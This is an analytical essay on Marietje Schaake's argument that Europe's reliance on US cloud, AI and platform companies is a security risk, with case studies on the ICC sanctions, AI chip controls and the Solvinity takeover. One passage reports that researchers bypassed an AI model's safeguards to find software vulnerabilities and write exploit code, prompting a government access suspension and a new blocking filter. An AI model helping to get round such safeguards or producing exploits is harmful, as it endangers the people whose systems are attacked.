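# Marietje Schaake on European digital sovereignty and dependence on US technology companies

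## Who Schaake is and how she moved from a US alliance to European independence

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy, born in Leiden in 1978. She sat in the European Parliament for the liberal party Democrats 66 (D66) from 2009 to 2019, then moved to Stanford University, where she is a fellow at the Cyber Policy Center and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She has written two books, *The Tech Coup* (2024) and, in Dutch, *De Machtscode* ("The Power Code", 2026), which is about the contest of interests behind AI. In columns, interviews and papers for legislators, she argues that Europe's reliance on American cloud, AI and platform companies endangers its security and democracy, and that Europe needs digital sovereignty. This is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to make decisions about the technology it relies on without outside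 coercion. Schaake often calls it "tech sovereignty".

In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake argues that technology companies have fought off regulation in the name of innovation and have begun to take power from governments. Her examples include facial recognition firms that track citizens for the police and spyware firms that sell intelligence tools to anyone who can pay. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with the editor Justin Hendrix just before the book's publication, she described the coup as a power grab by an ecosystem of companies, including data centre builders and microchip makers that most people never think about. She sees no source of legitimacy for the decisions such companies make about national security, land or natural resources, and no way to hold anyone to account for them. This argument applies to technology companies whatever their nationality. Her argument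 about American companies in particular came later, and is based on how much of Europe's technology comes from elsewhere.

### How much Europe depends on others

Schaake told the Green European Journal that technology is no longer a sector but "a layer of almost everything". Engineers describe technology itself as a stack, with chips, cables and data centres at the bottom, then cloud services, AI models, and the applications people use at the top. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so a European app that runs on a foreign cloud depends on that cloud. When Amazon Web Services, one of the big American cloud providers, had an outage in October 2025, apps across Europe and systems used by the European Commission went offline, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *How the EU became a digital colony*.

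In the *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025), the European Parliament's industry committee wrote that the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. This is the broadest figure for Europe's dependence, and the vaguest. The committee gave no method, and it is unclear what total a single percentage covering chips, patents and software subscriptions would be measured against. "Non-EU" also includes Taiwan, South Korea, China and Britain, which people overlook when they repeat the number. Schaefer quotes the German conservative MEP Axel Voss as wanting to cut dependence on *US* technology services from 80% to 40% by 2030. If Voss took the 80% from the committee, he applied a figure for all non-EU countries to the US alone.

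Figures for the cloud market are firmer. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) tracks revenue from rented computing infrastructure, platforms that developers build on, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. It excludes finished software such as office suites and covers all of Europe, including Britain. European providers' share of that market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed near that level since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each.

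European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. They lost market share because their American competitors grew faster. According to Synergy Research Group, the American companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, calls that "an impossible hill to climb" for any company that wants to challenge them.

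The EU is usually said to have about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put its share at nearly 5%, against about 75% for the United States and 14% for China. They warn in a footnote that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represent government machines. The estimate is rough, but nothing newer contradicts it. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) still gave about 5% in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records instead, and found in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

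All of these AI shares count chips by location, so an American company's data centre in Ireland counts as European. Ownership is more lopsided, with Epoch AI estimating that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The European Parliament committee noted that European companies do not own most of the data centres in Europe. The share of AI computing under European control is probably well below 5%.

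### From a joint agenda to a break

Schaake began her career with close ties to the United States. She went to college in Ohio, held a fellowship in the US House of Representatives and advised the American ambassador to the Netherlands. In the European Parliament, she was vice-president of the delegation for relations with the United States and spoke for the liberal group on TTIP, the trade agreement that the EU and the United States were then trying to negotiate.

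Schaake's distrust of the companies predates her distrust of the American government. In *Power of law or law of power?* (Schaake, 2019), a lecture she gave in Vienna that September, she argued that if technology is the new governance, then the tech giants are the governors, and they have no democratic mandate. At the time, she called for Europe to lead in governing technology worldwide because she feared that authoritarian regimes and private companies would otherwise set the rules.

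Three weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, she saw a chance to write those rules with Washington. She and Tyson Barker, a former State Department official, laid out a three-part plan in *Democratic Source Code for a New U.S.-EU Tech Alliance* (Schaake and Barker, 2020). First, Biden's planned summit of democracies would take up the EU's push for human rights online and set consequences for those who use technology to silence dissent. Second, a US-EU Technology and Trade Council, chaired by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris, would work out common positions on platform regulation, research, data and cybersecurity. Third, the two sides would form democratic caucuses in international technical standards bodies, where they had lost influence to China. The US and EU set up a Trade and Technology Council the following year.

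In November 2020, Schaake and Barker described Brussels's "scramble for digital sovereignty" as partly an attempt to protect Europe from a United States "that could weaponize Europe's dependencies". That danger is central to Schaake's later work, but her response to it has changed. In 2020, she and Barker saw Europe's pursuit of sovereignty as a sign of broken trust after Donald Trump's first term, and they thought a new administration could earn that trust back.

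*US and EU need a pro-democratic consensus on how to govern technology* (Hendrix, 2021) summarises Schaake's January 2021 essay *Democracy First*, which makes much the same case in her own name. She blamed governments on both sides of the Atlantic for letting companies build services that disrupt democracy, and she thought the neglect of a common agenda was especially harmful while China offered a rival model. She saw the two sides drawing closer, most clearly on antitrust, where Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple all faced investigations. But she wrote that the US moving in a similar direction "does not mean the choice to cooperate has been ...".

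Her doubts grew during the Biden years, but she still favoured an alliance with the US. In the interview with the Green European Journal, she said that combining American military strength with European strength on rights could bring out "the best of both worlds", and she urged the EU to invest much more in an alliance of democracies. She also said that countries that normally look to Washington, including the Netherlands, were increasingly disappointed with the results of the relationship. She rejected American companies' argument that an unregulated US tech industry was democracy's best defence against China.

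In September 2024 she still gave the United States some credit. She told Hendrix that she had never expected much of Biden, because Congress was too divided to legislate, but that things were happening in the courts, the federal agencies and the states. She thought Biden's executive order on spyware went much further than anything the EU had done, and she was "hopeful that even the United States can correct some of the wrongs" of its hands-off years.

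Schaake lost that hope in the first months of Trump's second term. In February 2025 she called on Europe to decouple from American technology. In May she wrote of a radical break in the principles that had shaped the transatlantic relationship since the Second World War, in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (Schaake, 2025), prepared for an expert meeting of the Dutch Senate. She told the senators that Europe depended almost completely on American technology and had now lost its most important partner in security and democratic values, a combination she presented as a crisis.

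A month later she wrote a new introduction for the Dutch edition of her book, *De tech coup* (Atlas Contact, 2025). A critical journalist had asked her when the book came out whether "coup" was an exaggeration, but people now asked her whether the word was strong enough. She admitted that the alliance between Silicon Valley and the White House had gone further than she could have imagined while writing. Since nobody could count on the US to hold tech companies to account, she argued, hope rested on the EU. She wrote that Europeans should take responsibility for their own future "instead of hoping for an American change of power".

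Schaake gave her fullest account of the change in an October 2025 podcast interview, *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025). She said that while writing *The Tech Coup* she was "still hopeful" that Europe would find dependable allies in the US who also wanted to protect the public interest. Trump's deregulation and hostility to European law had ended that hope. "The transatlantic relation as we've known it is done," she said, and European leaders who kept appealing to history were refusing to accept it.

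Schaake told Radsch that dependence on US technology "was never really a topic" before, but it was a topic in her own 2020 article. She was not the only one whose position shifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described tech sovereignty as an agenda with firm roots in the EU that got a decisive push from the political rise of American tech companies under Trump. The same events pushed Schaake, who had known of the risk for years but had judged it bearable.

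### Sovereignty in a democracy and in an autocracy

For much of Schaake's career, people in her circle disliked the phrase "digital sovereignty". She won her seat in the summer of 2009, as Iranians protested against the result of their presidential election and people around the world shared an eyewitness's phone video of the killing of the demonstrator Neda Agha-Soltan. She told Hendrix that her hopes for what technology could do for democracy were at their peak then. To people who watched those events, a state asserting control over its part of the internet meant a censor trying to stop such videos. The governments that used the language of sovereignty confirmed this suspicion. The think tank CEPA described China's "cyber sovereignty" as a doctrine that rejects outside scrutiny of human rights and presumes state control over private data, and contrasted it with the American-led vision of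 an open, global internet.

In the October 2025 interview, the journalist and researcher Courtney Radsch, who met Schaake in Brussels around 2011, said activists used to treat digital sovereignty as a problem and asked whether its meaning had changed or only the times. Schaake answered that both had. She granted that in democracies and autocracies alike, sovereignty means that companies must obey the law of the land, but the consequences for people differ, above all for human rights defenders, journalists and critics of the government. In an EU member state, she said, a charter of fundamental rights protects such people from the authorities, and an autocracy has nothing of the kind. She added that democracies had supported the idea of an internet without borders because they expected it to spread democracy, and that a reckoning with that idea was "long overdue". By January 2026 she had fully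 reversed the activists' old view, calling sovereignty "an inherent right of democratic states" in *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model* (Schaake, 2026).

This distinction is sound, but it depends entirely on institutions. A rule that data must stay in the country can protect citizens from a foreign intelligence service or expose them to their own, and CEPA lists data localisation among the tools of the Chinese model. Only courts, a free press and enforceable rights prevent a government from using such a rule against its citizens. Schaake is confident that "any EU member state" has them, but her account of the United States is a reason for more caution. In the introduction to the Atlas Contact edition, she writes that checks and balances and the separation of powers had ceased to operate there within half a year. If that can happen in the oldest large democracy, a European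 government with new powers over its country's technology needs watching too.

### Principles and Washington

Schaake's position has changed mainly in her view of the US government. Her Vienna lecture described technology companies as governors without a mandate, and her paper for the Dutch Senate similarly calls them "the new sovereigns", companies that run whole technology stacks of their own. She has consistently wanted rules made by democratic legislatures, independent oversight and companies that answer to the public. In 2020 she thought the US government would help achieve this, but by 2025 she counted it among the obstacles.

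Schaake's proposed solution changed as her view of the problem did. Under her 2020 plan, the companies' American ownership mattered little, provided both governments held them to similar rules. Even in 2024, her main complaint to Hendrix about the EU was that its laws were patchy and that very few of them tackled corporate power directly. Since 2025 she has also wanted Europe to build and buy its own technology, which makes the owner's nationality important in a way it did not need to be for the argument of *The Tech Coup*. But a European cloud giant that nobody could hold to account would free Europe from dependence on Washington and still be an example of what the book condemns.

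Under a friendlier president, the threat of coercion would recede, but the companies would be as powerful as before. Schaake writes in the Atlas Contact introduction that it would be unwise to think the coup over once Elon Musk or Trump has left the scene. The companies' lasting power is a good reason to keep regulating them, but a weaker reason to separate from America, because in 2020, after four years of Trump, she still judged the alliance worth rebuilding. To justify the break, she has to show either that the damage is permanent, which nobody can know yet, or that Europe should not let its infrastructure depend on who wins American elections. The second is much easier to defend, because the EU has given itself five to seven years to triple its data-centre capacity, which is longer than a four-year presidential term.

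## Why she sees dependence on US technology as a security risk

In February 2025, shortly after Vice President J.D. Vance attacked Europe's record on free speech at the Munich Security Conference, Schaake wrote in the Financial Times that European leaders should "start treating the Silicon Valley giants as adversarial powers". She argued that Europe had to "strategically decouple" both from companies that were "seeking confrontation" and from those that were "vulnerable to being weaponised" by the US government. The American journalist Jesse Singal quoted the column at length to attack it in *The Technology Cope Is A Bad Idea In Europe, Too*.

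Set out as premises, her argument runs as follows:

1. Europe depends almost completely on American technology.
2. American companies must obey American law, and they increasingly side with the American administration.
3. That administration is hostile to European rules and interests.
4. So Washington, or a company acting on its own, can use the dependence to coerce Europe.

Market figures for cloud and AI computing largely support Schaake's claim that Europe depends on US technology, and companies based in the United States have to obey its laws. Her evidence for the companies' political loyalties is their conduct. In her paper for the Dutch Senate, she accused Meta of encouraging a trade war because it wanted Washington to punish the EU for a competition fine. She told Radsch that tech companies used to claim neutrality but were now "explicitly aligning themselves with this administration".

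As evidence of hostility, she cited American threats to weaken security guarantees and, later, Trump's threat to seize Greenland. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), described "a barrage of tariff threats" against countries with content regulation or antitrust laws, above all the EU. Schaake told the senators that dependence could become a means of pressure and even a weapon. She admitted the rest of Trump's term was hard to predict, but thought alarming developments already justified firm conclusions.

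The February column covers both companies that want a confrontation with Europe and companies that Washington can force into one. The argument about the second group is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on ill will from anyone in Silicon Valley.

### Orders for data

In January 2026, Schaake called the CLOUD Act and FISA "the elephants in the room" that American sellers of sovereign cloud services avoid discussing. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored on a server in Ireland. The act requires providers within US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. A US prosecutor can therefore obtain emails held in a Frankfurt data centre by serving an order on the American parent company, without going through a German court.

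FISA is for intelligence work. Congress added Section 702 to it in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' messages from American providers without a separate warrant for each target, and the targets normally never find out.

Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed American surveillance of allies in 2013, and *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces European distrust of American technology back at least that far. The fear now is that the US government will use what it reads against European governments. In The New World's *Can Europe unplug from Trump's America?*, the Dutch infrastructure expert Bert Hubert warned governments with email in the US cloud to be in "no doubt" that someone is reading it. Hubert gave no example, and Schaake's January column names no government that Washington has pressured in this way. Since US orders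 for such data are usually secret, the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

Encryption offers some protection, because the provider cannot hand over readable data if only the customer holds the key. Schaake acknowledges that some designs "truly fence off data from anyone's access", but says organisations typically use them only for highly sensitive material. Encryption also does not keep a service running if the provider has to withdraw it.

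### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. On 6 February 2025, Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions bar Americans and US companies from providing the target with financial, material or technological services. According to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the maximum criminal penalty for violating them is twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. A company therefore has good reason to cut off a sanctioned customer without waiting for a specific order.

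That May, AP's *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts had been frozen. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "sanctioned official" being disconnected, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also denied to journalists that the company had suspended services to the court, as heise online reported in *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

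Both can be true, since a company can stop serving one user while still serving the institution. Hugh Milward, Microsoft's British head of corporate affairs, then told MPs on the Business and Trade Committee that the ICC had decided to cut Khan off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared this to Parliament's digital service deciding whether an MP's email works. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this testimony and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

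Khan lost the account because of American sanctions, so who disabled it matters less to Schaake's argument than to Microsoft's reputation. Her January column says only that he lost digital services and financial accounts "following US sanctions". That is accurate, but she should have mentioned that Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court.

The case is the clearest example of the coercion she describes, because Washington used the sanctions to punish ICC officials for the court's investigations. By the end of 2025, however, the United States had sanctioned eleven officials but not the court itself, a narrower measure than people often suggest. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's work but not stopped investigations, and that the court still used Microsoft. In October 2025, the ICC confirmed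 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company.

Sanctions against the whole court are the greater fear. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering them, and Thorne thought they would "bring things to a halt". European software would protect the court from only part of the damage, because it can replace an email account but can't unfreeze a bank account.

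### Chips, cloud services and AI models

In his last weeks as president, Joe Biden adopted an export control rule that limited how many advanced American AI chips a number of countries, including some EU members, could import. *Get over your X*, a plan from the European Council on Foreign Relations for reducing dependence on American technology, explains that Biden wanted to stop chips from leaking to China. The Trump administration dropped the rule. The episode supports Schaake's view that the dependence is dangerous, because a friendly president had restricted Europe's supply for reasons unrelated to Europe, but it weakens her claim that Trump created the danger.

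The US government has never shut off cloud services to a whole European country. The usual scenario involves Greenland. The economist Cristina Caffarra told The New World that Trump could order Microsoft to disable services in Denmark while he tried to take the island. The closest precedent is in Ukraine, where the Trump administration had the American company Maxar cut off commercial satellite data to pressure Kyiv in negotiations with Russia.

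A US government order has already cut off access to AI models. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lawyers writing on Mondaq say the Commerce Department issued the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

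Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code for exploiting one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Anthropic objected that the government had not followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts, but it complied with the controls at once. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing.

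Many people in Europe saw their fears confirmed. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a step towards making cut-offs normal. Renew Europe, the European Parliament group that includes Schaake's party, condemned Trump for restricting European access in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access to the models, and that Brussels had to take the matter up with the White House. No comment by Schaake has been found, though she may have made one.

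The suspension shows that Washington can take an AI model away from Europeans overnight, and that an American company will comply even when it thinks the order is wrong. But it is poor evidence of hostility to Europe, because the order applied to every foreign country, the stated concern was a security flaw, and there is no sign that Washington demanded anything from the EU in return. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, which suggests a broader worry about powerful models. Europeans would have lost access under any administration with the same worry.

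### Choices by company owners

A chief executive can also use a company's position without an order from Washington. Schaake told the magazine Farsight that the companies were taking more and more decisions "without oversight, without a mandate, without accountability". Her main example is Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and controls the satellite internet service Starlink. In the interview with Radsch, she cited his support for the far right in Germany's February 2025 election. *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, which she co-wrote for Social Europe, also mentions his use of Starlink.

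Musk publicly supported the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which came second with its best result ever. It is unknown how many votes his support won the party. Schaake told the Dutch Senate that X and TikTok had played an important role in influencing elections in Germany and Romania, but she gave no source. TikTok was Chinese-owned at the time, so the Romanian case does little to support an argument about dependence on US technology.

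Ukraine's army relies on Starlink for its communications and has had little protection against losing the service. According to ECFR, American officials threatened to cut it off during talks over Ukrainian minerals. Musk, Starlink's owner, said that the "entire frontline" would collapse without it. When Poland's foreign minister replied that his country might look for another provider, Musk told him that there was no substitute.

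Microsoft has used this power too. In 2025, it disabled some cloud and AI services for Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of a Guardian investigation. Many people who worry about Musk would approve of that decision, but it still shows that an American company can withdraw services from a government on its own judgement.

### Objections to the argument

Singal thinks Schaake is blaming technology companies for "scary but fundamentally normal political tumult". He compares her column to what the writer Matt Yglesias called "the misinformation cope", the habit of attributing unwelcome election results to misinformation. He thinks it is short-sighted to focus on tech companies when Washington is warming to Vladimir Putin and Europe's far right is gaining votes.

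This objection has some force against her claims about the companies' political influence, because voters had many reasons to support the AfD and Schaake did not show that X was an important one. Her claims about elections are the weakest part of her case. The objection does not affect the point that American companies must obey American law, or the example of Khan losing his email. Schaake has also never relied on disinformation alone. She told Radsch that it was "very important", but that she saw a wider problem that included infrastructure and cybersecurity. She was describing her book rather than replying to Singal, but what she said answers most of his criticism.

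In April 2025, Microsoft's Brad Smith pledged that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe. CSIS reports that he also promised to store backups in Switzerland and to give Europeans access to the relevant data and code. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end".

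Under the pledge, American companies remain subject to American orders, but an order is not supposed to lead straight to a shutdown. The pledge's value depends on how quickly a court acts. ECFR notes that the US Supreme Court has limited the power of lower courts to block presidential orders, and doubts that any company could resist a determined administration. Anthropic received its directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and began to comply the same day. The pledge covers the suspension of cloud operations in Europe, which is not what happened to Khan, and it would not stop a valid demand for data.

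Schaake's January column does not discuss the pledge. She argues more generally that the companies remain "answerable to American courts" and are "increasingly treated as instruments of American politics". This explains why a promise cannot make a service independent, but it overlooks how the promise could still help a government that has no alternative today. Backups and a few months' delay would give that government time to move its most important systems.

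American companies would lose business if Washington cut Europe off, which is a better reason to doubt that it would. Milward said that if Microsoft willingly cut off customers, "we would not have a business for very long". He added that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so the US government also has an interest in keeping European customers. CSIS considers a kill switch a far bigger escalation than tariffs and expects that even the threat of one could drive European customers away. The EU could retaliate with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it answer economic pressure with measures such as heavy taxes on American tech companies. But at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, would have to agree, and ECFR thinks Europe's military dependence on the United States makes retaliation unlikely.

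All this makes a complete shutdown unlikely, but it offers less protection against the smaller measures that Washington has taken, since sanctions on one prosecutor cost Microsoft almost nothing. The government also ordered the suspension of Fable 5, even though it was expensive for Anthropic. The risk to American business was already known, since the Soufan Center's *Europe Technological Decoupling* (2026) had reported four months earlier that European governments were starting to leave American platforms.

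The same commercial interest counts against Schaake's description of the companies as "adversarial powers". Her January column describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google "racing to reassure customers" before those customers switch to European providers. Companies that fear losing European customers have a reason to oppose Washington when it threatens their business there. Farrell warned in *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War* that they were putting that market at risk by getting close to Trump. Microsoft and Anthropic fit the description "vulnerable to being weaponised" much better than "seeking confrontation", which fits Musk.

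GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* makes a case against Schaake's remedy. It accepts that American coercion is destroying trust, but argues that splitting the shared technology stack would be expensive and self-defeating for both sides. Schaake acknowledges that independence has a cost, and told Farsight that American pressure would test "which price are we willing to pay for our sovereignty". The risk she describes justifies paying the most for independence in services that a state cannot do without for even a few weeks, and much less for the rest.

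## What she counts as sovereign and how governments should buy and build it

Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell European customers "sovereign cloud" services, promising local data storage and local operational control. Schaake rejected the label in her January 2026 column for the Financial Times, writing that sovereignty "entails ownership, control and the capacity to make autonomous decisions free from external coercion". "Technology is either sovereign or it is foreign," she wrote. She borrowed a joke from the cybersecurity expert Fleur van Leusden, who compares sovereignty sold as a service to vegan chicken breast. A ministry that rents a sovereign cloud from Microsoft gets some control but no ownership, and US law still applies to Microsoft wherever the servers are.

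Her definition is better than her slogan, because control and freedom from coercion come in degrees. The systems that she admits shut everyone out are a good test of both. She mentions "zero trust" designs and "air-gapped" storage in her column as if they were one thing. A zero-trust system checks every user and every request, even from inside the network. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. American companies can supply both. If a ministry runs American software on its own disconnected machines and holds the only keys, the vendor can neither hand over readable data nor switch the service off. The ministry still needs updates and spare parts, but it has most of what Schaake's definition requires. She points out that such systems are rare, but that doesn't make them less sovereign.

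A European headquarters doesn't guarantee independence either. Propp (2026) notes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that the French provider OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged complying with the CLOUD Act, and that Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to hand over data. Any European provider that does enough business in America will face the same demands.

### The sale of Solvinity

Schaake warned that a takeover can "instantly alter the sovereign status of critical infrastructure". Her example was Solvinity, an Amsterdam cloud company that runs the infrastructure behind DigiD, the login that 16.5 million people use to file Dutch tax returns, see their medical records and apply for benefits. Computer Weekly's *US bid for Dutch ID infrastructure raises sovereignty concerns* reports 645 million DigiD logins in 2025. Logius, the government's digital agency, keeps control of the DigiD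 application and its data processing. Schaake therefore overstates Solvinity's role when she says it "hosts" citizens' identity, although DigiD can't run without the company's infrastructure.

In November 2025, the American IT company Kyndryl, a spin-off from IBM, announced it would buy Solvinity. A petition against the sale drew 140,000 signatures, and parliament's digital affairs committee questioned Logius, outside experts and Kyndryl. Lokke Moerel, a professor of ICT law at Tilburg University, pointed to American sanctions, which a president can impose without the judicial process the CLOUD Act involves. Kyndryl promised that the data would stay in the Netherlands and that nobody outside the EU would have the technical means to read it or switch off the service. It also promised to go to a Dutch court if its American headquarters tried to make it break these promises. Sarah El Boujdaini,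 an MP for Schaake's party D66, replied that the US government could demand data and forbid the company to tell its customers.

State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts, also of D66, blocked the sale in late May 2026 after the government's investment screening bureau advised against it. She used chapter 14a of the Telecommunications Act, which lets the government forbid a buyer from taking control of a telecoms company if that could threaten the public interest. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, told parliament that officials weigh the buyer, the structure of the deal and the target's activities. Digital autonomy is not a separate criterion in the law, though it can play a part. She refused to publish her reasons for blocking the sale. Propp writes that the government cited the CLOUD Act, which Aerdts neither confirmed nor denied in her answers. Outsiders therefore cannot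 tell whether the government reasoned as Schaake does.

Solvinity challenged the ban in June, according to NL Times' *Solvinity, company behind DigiD, appeals against government ban on U.S. takeover* (2026). A month later the Rotterdam court refused to suspend it because the company could await the outcome of its objection without irreversible harm, Hart van Nederland's *Rechtbank laat verbod op overname DigiD-beheerder in stand* (2026) reports. The judge decided only that the ban could stay in place for the time being, so Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) overstates the ruling when it describes it as confirmation of the ban. The same article reports that the company behind Solvinity has lodged a further appeal. The case was still open as of 3 December 2026.

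The city of Amsterdam made digital autonomy a criterion in a cloud tender for the first time, and Solvinity ranked first. "We thought: a nice Dutch company," deputy mayor Alexander Scholtes told the MPs. News of the Kyndryl bid followed soon after. A British private equity firm already owned 60% of Solvinity, and private equity firms generally buy companies to sell them again. Schaake doesn't mention the British owner in her column, although by her own either-or test Solvinity was foreign before Kyndryl's bid.

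On 6 May, three weeks before the ban, Logius extended its contract with Solvinity to August 2028 at the latest, because it had no time to hold a tender and complete a handover of six to twelve months before the old contract ended. If Aerdts had approved the sale, DigiD would probably have run on an American-owned platform for up to two years. Checking a supplier's nationality at signing does not prevent this, so governments also need a right to end the contract if the supplier's owner changes, and a realistic way to use that right.

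### Contracts as leverage

Schaake told Radsch that governments should use procurement as leverage, with new criteria for new contracts and others that "would allow the rescinding of existing contracts". In her January column she added that governments will have to write sovereignty into contracts and secure it through the location and design of products. She does not specify what would justify ending a contract. Obvious grounds include a change in the supplier's ownership and a failure to deliver because of foreign sanctions. A government that cancelled without grounds in the contract would risk having to pay the supplier damages.

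This is in tension with her claim that "true sovereignty cannot be purchased", which implies that no contract term can supply it. A good contract can at most preserve the government's right to leave a supplier, and the government can use that right only if someone has built an alternative.

European procurement rules are a further obstacle. Scholtes told parliament that a city may ask bidders about their expertise and flexibility but may not choose between them based on who owns them. The Dutch government plans to hold the next DigiD tender under its procurement law for defence and security, which gives it more room to limit risks to national security. A school probably could not use that law to buy an email service.

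Schaake told Radsch that European taxpayers are "subsidizing the success of Silicon Valley" and "feeding the monster that's attacking them". Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, reports that EU member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the large American cloud companies, sixty times the value of the European Commission's recent €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services. Paying a supplier for a service is not a subsidy, but these contracts do help fund the research and data centres that keep the American companies ahead. They matter less to the companies than Schaake implies, since Meyers describes public procurement as a fairly small part of European cloud demand. Cancelling contracts abruptly would therefore hurt public services well before it hurt Amazon.

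At the Dutch Senate's expert meeting in May 2025, Schaake made the more modest proposal of mapping dependencies on tech companies, so that governments could find the greatest risks and direct alternatives there. According to the official transcript, Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025), she said it was hard to find out even what the Netherlands spends on cloud computing in a year, or what universities have agreed with tech companies. Testimony at the Solvinity hearings supported her argument. Evelyn Austin, director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, told MPs that nobody had yet answered the simple question of which infrastructure to secure first.

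### European companies or public infrastructure

"I think everybody agrees we need a Euro stack," Schaake told Radsch. EuroStack is a proposal for European-controlled technology at every layer, from chips to applications, and also the name of the industry campaign for it. EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) turns the idea into a two-step test for public tenders:

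1. The bidder's ultimate parent company must have its headquarters and legal seat in the EU or in an associated country such as Norway or Switzerland, and must be free of decisive outside control. Anyone who fails is out.
2. Buyers then set minimum standards and score the remaining bids on open technology, operations run from Europe, protection of data, and contribution to the European economy, including where the company does its research.

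Solvinity would have failed at the first step because of its British owner. The test is stricter than Amsterdam's, but it covers ownership only at the time of the tender, so a company could still pass and then be sold.

The campaign estimates that dependence costs Europe €360 billion a year in lost economic value. It does not estimate the cost of replacing the foreign technology, so nobody can judge whether the plan is good value. Its backers are European tech executives, whose companies would win many of the reserved contracts.

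Schaake's own vision seems to give public bodies a larger role than this. Her Senate paper, which she based on *The Tech Coup*, presents European technology as a chance to bring technology back "under the democratic roof". In her testimony, she asked senators to strengthen the public role in communications, "from satellites to social media", and in education, health care and government itself. She said regulation can correct a market but can do little to build alternatives. According to its blurb, her *De Machtscode* shows why and how Europe and the Netherlands should find a political answer to the struggle for power over AI. But the concrete steps she proposed to the senators, such as easier access to capital and no cuts to universities, would help private companies at least as much as public bodies.

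Two other speakers at the same meeting were clearer about ownership. The legal scholar Reijer Passchier warned against creating a European Big Tech, because in thirty years Europe would have the problem that America and China have now. He wanted governments to buy from smaller companies. Marleen Stikker, of the Amsterdam research institute Waag Futurelab, wanted open standards, open-source software and "commons", meaning shared resources that a community, rather than the state or a company, runs through a foundation or association. Vanja Carlsson argues in Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can't Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that the EU has so far relied on private capital to build digital sovereignty, so public institutions may gain little real autonomy.

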